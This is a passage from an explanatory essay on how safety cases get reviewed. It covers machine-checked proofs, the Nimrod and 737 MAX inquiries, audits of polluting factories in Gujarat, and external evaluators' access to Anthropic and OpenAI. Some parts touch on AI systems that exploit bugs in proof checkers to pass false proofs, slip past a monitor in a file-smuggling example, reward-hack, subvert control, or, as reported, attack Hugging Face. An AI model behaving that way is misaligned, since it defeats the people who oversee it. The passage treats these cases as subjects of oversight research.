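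Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this can't be taken as the error rate, because nobody knows how many of the others had been read carefully by then. At one manuscript a week, an expert would need almost 14 years to read them all. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

Lipton, who had hosted the dissection of Deolalikar's paper, was one of the sharpest critics. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after people have read, criticised and used it, and that this process depends on a limited supply of human attention. They distinguish posting a result from submitting it to that process. Their argument gives no reason to think the manuscripts are wrong, but it explains why a developer could publish thousands of pages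 of safety documents and still have had almost no review.

### What a machine can check

About 290 of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts included Lean code. Such a check catches mistakes such as sign errors, and referees would have much less to do if more authors used one.

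A proof checker verifies that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code. People still have to check that the code matches what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would see the error at once, and no proof of the statement would pass the check.

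Errors that make a statement weaker are more dangerous, because the proof may still pass. Xena found that the code for around 38 of the 290 manuscripts, or 13%, did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claimed to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code proved the main result.

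The machine-checked classification of finite simple groups shows how much this kind of review can find and how much it leaves to people. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company used dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Most of the errors found in the published work were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions. But Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve, about one for every 440 pages.

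The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it differently in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The classification was famous and generations of specialists had relied on it, but this had not ensured that someone checked every part.

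Readers may be less careful when they already believe the conclusion. Zeilberger (2026) describes how a Google DeepMind project that translates papers into Lean found a faulty step in one of his papers that the referees had missed. He suspects the referees read the passage a little too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was true. Reviewers who expect an AI system to be safe could easily make the same mistake.

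The statement of the classification in the new code depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If the code defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But if a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true and provable, just weaker than people thought.

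In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage. This seems plausible, since every later proof that used a bad definition would inherit the mistake.

Checking a theorem by machine also doesn't check the written proof published with it, because the two proofs can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the machine-checked Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This matters more to somebody who plans to reuse the written argument, as developers do when they adapt a safety case for the next model, than to somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

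### Checking the checker

The program that checks Lean proofs is public code, and people had found very few serious faults in it until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's checker and its alternatives. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without instructions to do so.

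Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that anything it accepts is consistent, as long as the underlying set theory is too. AI wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), any remaining faults are most likely in the compiler. The developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, which depends on different software.

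This uses redundancy more carefully than running many programs and hoping they fail independently. The proof covers mistakes in the method, which both versions would share, and the second version covers a kind of fault that the proof can't.

A formal check could help with part of an AI safety case. In the file-smuggling example, "no attempt will succeed" would not pass the check if it were derived only from "the monitor flags every attempt". The assumption that all outgoing traffic passes through the monitor would appear in the code as an explicit premise, which a reviewer could send to an engineer. But the check would succeed whether or not the premise was true, and it would not cover damage the model might do without sending any files.

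### What brings readers

Deolalikar's proof attracted readers because the problem was famous and he seemed serious. Amateurs and professionals had already produced dozens of other supposed solutions to the same problem, and most had received little expert attention. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared in Lean in November 2026, people rushed to check it, and con-leche was already available for them to use. Few safety cases could attract as many readers as these two proofs did.

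Money can draw readers to less glamorous work, though paying more may not draw many more of them. Sridhar and Ng (2021) studied data from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes and employed one of the two researchers. They concluded that bounties are cost-effective, but estimated that raising rewards by 10% brought in only about 1% to 2% more valid reports. Many of the searchers evidently also cared about other things, such as reputation or learning. Permission to search and the promise of a reply may therefore matter more than the size of the reward.

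It also helps if checking is easy. Con-leche can check Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check a paper before anyone else reads it. By contrast, Xena's guide describes how its author first tried to run Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own computer, which ran out of memory. He could not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

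Developers can make some parts of a safety case almost as easy to check as a Lean proof. A company could publish the 200 smuggling attempts, the monitor's response to each, and a short program that recalculates the result. A sceptical reader could then confirm the arithmetic in a few minutes and move on to devising a cleverer attempt.

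## Accident inquiries: how expert safety reviews missed fatal flaws

Heartbleed went undetected for two years mainly because hardly anyone was responsible for looking for such flaws. Official accident inquiries describe reviews in which people had that responsibility, with the expertise and access to carry it out, but still missed a fatal flaw. Investigators can obtain internal emails and question the people involved, so they often learn how a confidential review was conducted.

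### The Nimrod's unread safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped into a compartment in the lower fuselage and ignited on a duct at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression.

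The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why the air force had been flying an aircraft with this flaw. In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009), he traced the danger to design decisions from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed it in time. The Nimrod's actual safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

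The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work. Its staff listed the aircraft's hazards but left 40% of them "open", with work still to do, and 30% "unclassified", without a risk rating. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately withheld the number of hazards it had left open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE apologised unreservedly for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

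A project team at the Ministry of Defence then had to settle the outstanding hazards. The team put a fairly junior person in charge of the work, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and rated H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

The defence technology company QinetiQ was the project's independent adviser. It never clarified what that role involved, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the key handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. A careful reader with no expertise in fuel systems would probably have noticed the open hazards.

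Three organisations nominally checked H73, but the ministry and QinetiQ relied on BAE's work instead of checking it, so their reviews added little to the chance of catching the danger.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork. Reorganisation and a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years also distracted the ministry. Even after a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the ministry was still completing the safety case, nobody looked more closely.

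*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the equipment wrote long documents in obscure language, and auditors checked the procedure rather than the argument. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint about auditors to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, years before the Nimrod was lost.

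Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own short "risk cases", with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He chose this name over "safety cases" to discourage authors from assuming at the start that the equipment was safe. According to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority.

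### How the 737 MAX changed during its review

The Nimrod's reviewers neglected documents they already had. With the 737 MAX, Boeing changed a system after the American officials who certified the plane had assessed it, and did not tell them much of what it knew.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

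The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) explains that the FAA amended an existing certificate because the aircraft was the twelfth derivative of the 737. The review for an amendment concentrates on what is new. The FAA also delegated much of the checking to employees whom Boeing paid but who acted on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA eventually left them to approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

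Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. It would act only if two different kinds of sensor showed that the aircraft was in such a turn, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test flights revealed poor handling at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the requirement for the second kind of sensor and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now make MCAS move the tail about four times as far as the original limit, and do so again soon after the pilot had corrected it. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key FAA certification engineers did not.

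The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes other information that Boeing kept from the FAA. Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would react to unwanted tail movements within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed not to describe MCAS outside the company as a new function, because doing so might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to this. In 2015 another such employee asked colleagues whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS by mistake, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

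After the second crash, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), this Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the certification documents never treated MCAS as one complete function and that information about it reached separate groups in fragments. The experts thought the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if its staff had fully understood it. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), they also faulted the FAA for its limited involvement and found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did certification work.

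The House committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its management for a lack of openness, and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. It also publicised an FAA estimate, made after the first crash, that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not repaired. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

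Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report matches the technical review on the central points, and that review included FAA representatives, who had little reason to exaggerate the agency's failings. The flaws were also not obscure. The first three safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) summary of its examination of the redesigned aircraft were the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the tail.

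### A panel that worked

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a large study of the risk of reactor accidents, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team used event trees, which start from one failure and trace what could follow, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. The team assigned a probability to each step to estimate how often a reactor core would melt. The executive summary compared this risk favourably with those of driving, flying and hurricanes.

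After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, and about this summary in particular, the NRC set up a review group in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved. They spent a year on the review and took testimony from the industry, the NRC's staff and outside scientists.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method and urged the NRC to use it more widely, especially to decide which dangers needed the most attention. But they found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. They could not tell whether its estimate of the chance of a core melt was too high or too low. The data were often inadequate, some of the statistical methods were wrong,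 and the study dealt poorly with events such as fires that can disable several safety systems at once.

One of their examples came from a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, in which the last four working pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours because their shared supply of compressed air had run out. Rasmussen's team instead assumed that such valves fail at random, after five and a half hours on average, which implied a 1 − *e*^(−1), or 63%, chance of their failing sooner, when the reactor was in more danger. The same reasoning would give a car that ran out of petrol after 250 miles about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on its next tank.

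The group also checked a reply from the study's staff to critics who worried about contaminated groundwater. The staff had written that if the water reached a relatively small river, the level of radioactive strontium would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues redid the calculation with the study's published figures, as any reader could have done, and got a level ten times the limit.

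Outsiders had already found much of what was wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) had challenged the government's use of the study as reassurance. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had published critiques that raised essentially the same issues as Lewis's group in greater detail, according to its own *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. But EPRI disagreed about the study's overall numbers, which it thought were most likely too pessimistic. One company told the group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft were still in the final version.

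These critics had struggled to get a proper answer. The study was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers had to search through one appendix after another to find the basis for a number. The staff also received so many comments, from experts and others, that the good ones were hard to pick out. Lewis and colleagues thought that the staff had become defensive and evaded some valid criticism. The panel's main contribution was therefore to sort through objections that others had raised and give the best ones enough authority that the NRC could not easily ignore them. In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable.

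None of the panel's members was an expert on human error, although the study's results depended heavily on it, and they were surprised that so few outside comments dealt with it. They suspected that the study underrated operators' ability to rescue a failing reactor, but accepted that it might also have overlooked serious mistakes. Six months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misunderstood a leak of cooling water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. One accident can't show that the panel was wrong about operators in general, but this one involved human error, a subject in which the panel had said it lacked expertise.

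### Six ways to miss a flaw, or fail to act on it

When each reviewer has a narrow remit, nobody may see the whole danger. The FAA's staff received MCAS in fragments, and the panel on the Skipjack cipher similarly left parts of the surrounding system for later. One more reviewer allowed to trace MCAS from the sensor to the tail would have helped more than ten assigned to separate pieces. Publishing a full description would probably have helped too, because airline pilots had good reason to ask what would happen if the sensor failed.

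A review can also become outdated when the design changes. After March 2016, additional experts reading the original assessment would have seen the old figure of 0.6 degrees for how far MCAS could move the tail. Requiring a new review after any change of that size would have been more useful than adding experts. Publishing the assessment might have exposed the outdated figure if a test pilot who knew the new one had read it and spoken up.

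Reviewers who depend on the designer for information miss whatever the designer leaves out. The material Boeing gave the FAA did not include the ten-second simulator result. Publishing that material would not have revealed the result, but a restricted review with more reviewers could have, if they had been free to search test records or question test pilots in private.

The presumption that the aircraft was safe undermined the Nimrod review, even though the relevant information was available. Like the monitor's perfect score in the file-smuggling example, 30 years without this kind of fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because it does not firmly rule out a 9.5% chance of one each year. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and the roughly 15 years of experience with it by 2004 do not firmly rule out even an 18% yearly chance. Outsiders with no attachment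 to the aircraft might have questioned its record, but the most promising additional readers were the crews and engineers at its base. They knew how the aircraft behaved in practice, and circulating the safety case to them would not have required publishing details of a military aircraft.

People in a group may defer to one another even when they have doubts. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave described a culture at the ministry that rewarded conformity over asking awkward questions, and warned that consensus can give false comfort. The Boeing employee who represented the FAA in 2013 had a similar incentive to agree with colleagues. Lewis's group handled disagreement better. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that core melts were very unlikely, and the group included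 his doubt in a footnote to its report's summary. Outside reviewers who write down their views separately should find it easier to dissent than colleagues in a meeting. Publication also allows criticism from people who have no colleagues to offend, but it doesn't make employees freer to speak.

Finally, reviewers may find a danger but lack the power to act on it. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC gave too little attention to small leaks of cooling water and human error, which Rasmussen's team had identified as important contributors to the risk. Both played a part at Three Mile Island. The Boeing employee who asked about a single faulty sensor had no power to change the design. More reviewers would not have solved either problem, but publishing the findings sometimes can, because it informs others who do have the power to act. After the second MAX crash, China and then many other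 countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. If the FAA had published its estimate of 15 further crashes in December 2018, some of those countries might have acted before the second crash. QinetiQ's failure was different because it could have refused to sign.

### Successful reviews go uncounted

Accident inquiries cover a biased sample of safety reviews, because governments rarely investigate a review that prevented a disaster. Suppose 1,000 designs each contain one fatal flaw, reviewers catch 950 of the flaws, and 10 of the remaining 50 cause accidents. Inquiries will then describe ten failed reviews. They would describe the same number if reviewers had caught none of the flaws and only 1% of the flaws had caused accidents. The inquiries therefore can't show whether reviewers catch 95% of fatal flaws or none.

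Investigators also know in hindsight which hazard mattered. Before the fire, the ministry's team saw H73 in a long list of hazards, most of which never destroyed an aircraft. Haddon-Cave found bad safety cases throughout the armed forces, and most of the equipment they covered did not fail catastrophically. The six failures are real, but they must also occur in many reviews that nobody investigates because no accident follows.

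The Rasmussen study contains a likely example of an uncounted success. In one of the two reactor types it examined, a problem with a check valve was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt. The affected reactors already had a remedy in place by the time Lewis's group reported. Any accident this prevented would not have led to an inquiry.

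## Who pays the reviewer, sets the scope and controls publication

Boeing paid the people who checked much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. An accident inquiry can't establish whether that arrangement explains what they missed, because nobody can rerun the certification with checkers paid by someone else. Four economists made this kind of comparison in a trial with polluting factories in India. Their trial is the strongest evidence on whether reviewers report differently once the party under review stops choosing and paying them.

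### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a yearly audit for factories with a high potential to pollute. The factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year for about a day each time, measures the pollution in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors must have relevant degrees and be recertified every two years. A team may audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

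*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $210 to $320 at the time), while a thorough audit cost the auditor roughly 20,000 to 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

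The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a different system in 2009 and 2010. They chose auditors for these factories at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Technical staff from other institutions repeated a random fifth of the auditors' visits, usually within about a week, and took their own readings. In the second year the researchers ranked the auditors by accuracy and paid the most accurate third 52,500 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

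Under the old system, auditors put 73% of their readings for particles in chimney smoke just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). When other technicians repeated the measurements, only 19% of readings fell in that band, and pollution was generally much higher than the auditors had reported. Under the new system, auditors put 39% of readings in the band, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements, so the gap shrank from 54 percentage points to 25. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, but a good deal of misreporting apparently continued even though the auditors knew their measurements might be repeated.

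The factories changed their behaviour too. A survey about six months after the last audits found lower pollutant concentrations at factories under the new system than at those in the other group. The survey left out closed factories, and slightly more had closed in the other group, so counting closed factories as emitting nothing would narrow the gap somewhat.

Duflo and her colleagues also tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution. They had retired officials make extra visits to a random half of a larger sample of factories, which roughly doubled government inspections from two a year to four. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but in the preliminary analysis they did not pollute significantly less. The researchers think too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment. A developer that invites more evaluators without giving anyone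 a duty to act on their findings could get a similar result.

### Why the changes can't be separated

Each factory under the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial shows that the package worked but not which change mattered most. Random assignment stopped auditors from winning next year's business by pleasing the factory, and central payment stopped the factory from withholding the fee. The repeat visits made it risky for auditors to invent readings.

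The auditors also earned more under the new system, receiving 45,000 rupees, nearly double the roughly 24,000 that factories under the old system reported paying. The higher fee covered the cost of taking every sample, so some auditors may have reported more accurately simply because they could now afford to do the work. They had also volunteered for the new system, and may have been keener than most to audit properly.

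The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes. Comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, because by the second year auditors had also learned that the repeat visits really happened. To separate the effects of the changes, researchers would have needed more groups of factories, such as one with central payment and no repeat visits.

Repeat visits may work less well for AI reviews because there are so few reviews. If a random fifth of visits were rechecked, an auditing team that falsified readings on three visits to each of ten factories would have about a 0.1% chance (0.8^30) of escaping every recheck. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that cut corners in three assessments would have a 51% chance (0.8^3). Rechecking every assessment would solve that, but it would use up the time of people who could otherwise review something new.

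Technicians in Gujarat could also measure the right answer, or something close to it, a few days later. A second AI review team could repeat a sample of interviews, rerun some tests and recheck a monitor's logs, but it could not confirm by measurement that the chance of a catastrophe is really "very low".

### Dependence without a fee

METR, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, avoids the Gujarat auditors' most obvious conflict of interest because it has taken no money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. The companies do let it run their models free of charge. For its assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic in late 2026, METR used this free access mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny. The same arrangement applies to METR's other risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend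 assessing risks of loss of control*.

METR has a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers even when they do not pay it, because it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR's staff acknowledged in the *Frontier Risk Report* that they set a high bar for contesting redactions because they wanted to keep good relations. For the same reason, they left out some weak claims that were unflattering to the companies.

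An evaluator can reasonably leave out weak claims, but its report becomes biased if it cuts those that count against the company and keeps those in the company's favour. Readers of the public report can't check for this because they don't see what was cut. Funding the evaluator through donations would not remove the pressure to favour the company, because the evaluator would still need access to the company's systems. It might resist that pressure better if a regulator guaranteed its access for the following year, whatever it wrote.

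### From a veto to a right to redact

The terms METR accepted from Anthropic improved for readers during the autumn of 2026. When Jurkovic and colleagues published their lightweight review on 20 October, Anthropic still had the right to veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only minor changes, which altered none of the conclusions.

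Anthropic could redact non-public information from the two documents that METR published on 5 November. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also state its main conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

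A veto over publication and a reviewer's reluctance to criticise mislead readers in different ways. Suppose a fifth of safety cases have a serious flaw, and a reviewer finds the flaw 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer reports every flaw they find, a safety case with a favourable report still has a 9% chance of a serious flaw (0.08 / 0.88). If the reviewer writes a favourable report for half of the cases in which they find a flaw, the chance rises to 15% (0.14 / 0.94).

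If the reviewer is honest but the developer vetoes every critical report, favourable reports are as reliable as before, at 9%, but readers lose the warnings. Readers who know that a review took place can still notice that its report is missing, so it helps when evaluators announce their reviews before they start. Outsiders cannot, however, notice a criticism that the reviewer decided not to write down.

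METR soon used its right to disclose redactions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because the best evidence of how fast a company's research is moving includes its methods and unreleased results, which competitors would also want to see. But Anthropic decided what to redact, and it also had an interest in how the risk looked. METR's disclosure showed readers how much they were taking on trust, but they still could not check the redacted evidence.

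Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's general reasons for confidentiality. Some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

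Anthropic argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test. It is less clear whether anyone can meet the operational part, since an embedded evaluator works with the company's models and needs its permission to return.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that having trusted people read secret evidence can be enough (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for an auditor simply to verify a company's claims. Developers rarely make standardised, falsifiable claims, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An AI evaluator therefore often has to invent a method as well as apply it,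 whereas a financial auditor can use rules that have already been debated in public. Other researchers can't improve the evaluator's method if they never see the evidence it produced.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge, and the public had recently learned how OpenAI's autonomous AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The November pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are the first agreements OpenAI has made since that promise.

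Apollo Research's four-month pilot examines whether models try to subvert the means of aligning or controlling them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring.

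Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and tests, and documents from safety cases. They will judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", which is earning a high score without doing the intended task. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

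Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, analyse what happens inside a model during training, mainly so that OpenAI's own researchers can make improvements, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. An outside specialist who helps fix a training run can be very useful but is a poor choice to certify that the run went well.

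The agreements give OpenAI several ways to limit what evaluators publish. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce isn't allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those can be the company's most capable models, so the public may learn about a problem in an older model without learning that its successor has the same problem.

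Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This arrangement is close to what Brundage and colleagues recommend, but its value depends on whether the committee acts on what Transluce tells it.

OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosures of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and a period of "responsible disclosure" before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had already asked in September for time to fix findings before evaluators published them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because attackers could use a published vulnerability before anyone fixed it. Delay is harder to justify for a finding that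 a safety argument does not hold, because attackers gain little from learning that, and the people deciding whether to use the model may need to know at once.

### Talking to employees

OpenAI's rules for conversations with staff matter most for flaws that documents don't show. In the file-smuggling example, an engineer might know that an old server has a second internet connection, read that evaluators are in the building, and want to tell them.

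Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an engineer whom OpenAI has not put on Apollo's list of approved contacts. Apollo can publish what it learns from the engineer only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There are sensible reasons for such rules. An employee may repeat a rumour or misunderstand another team's work. An attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. METR's written checklist for Anthropic had a similar purpose. Apollo might also be able to confirm the second connection from network records, if its agreement lets it see them.

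The requirement to involve OpenAI first is harder to defend. It lets the company learn which employee wanted to talk, so an engineer who fears the consequences may never make contact. METR wanted its interviews at Anthropic to check the company's own answers, and a conversation is a weaker check if management must be notified first.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics say that OpenAI did not deliver what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told a reporter that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees' casual discussions can show an outsider which questions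 to ask. Transluce itself had written that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

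Both descriptions can be accurate, because raw reasoning and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) are far more than outside testers usually get but less than an employee sees. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. He adds that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its separate commitments to the White House. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will give a better idea of whether the initial limits were temporary.

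The dispute with Apollo is about scope. Apollo had argued in September that testing a finished model is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that some of the worst risks come from models a company is already using internally. Apollo's four questions therefore covered the stages from training to internal use.

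By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot to one part of one model's training, which OpenAI disputes. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo feared that it might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so. If Apollo is right about the scope, it may answer its question about training well but can hardly answer its questions about internal use.

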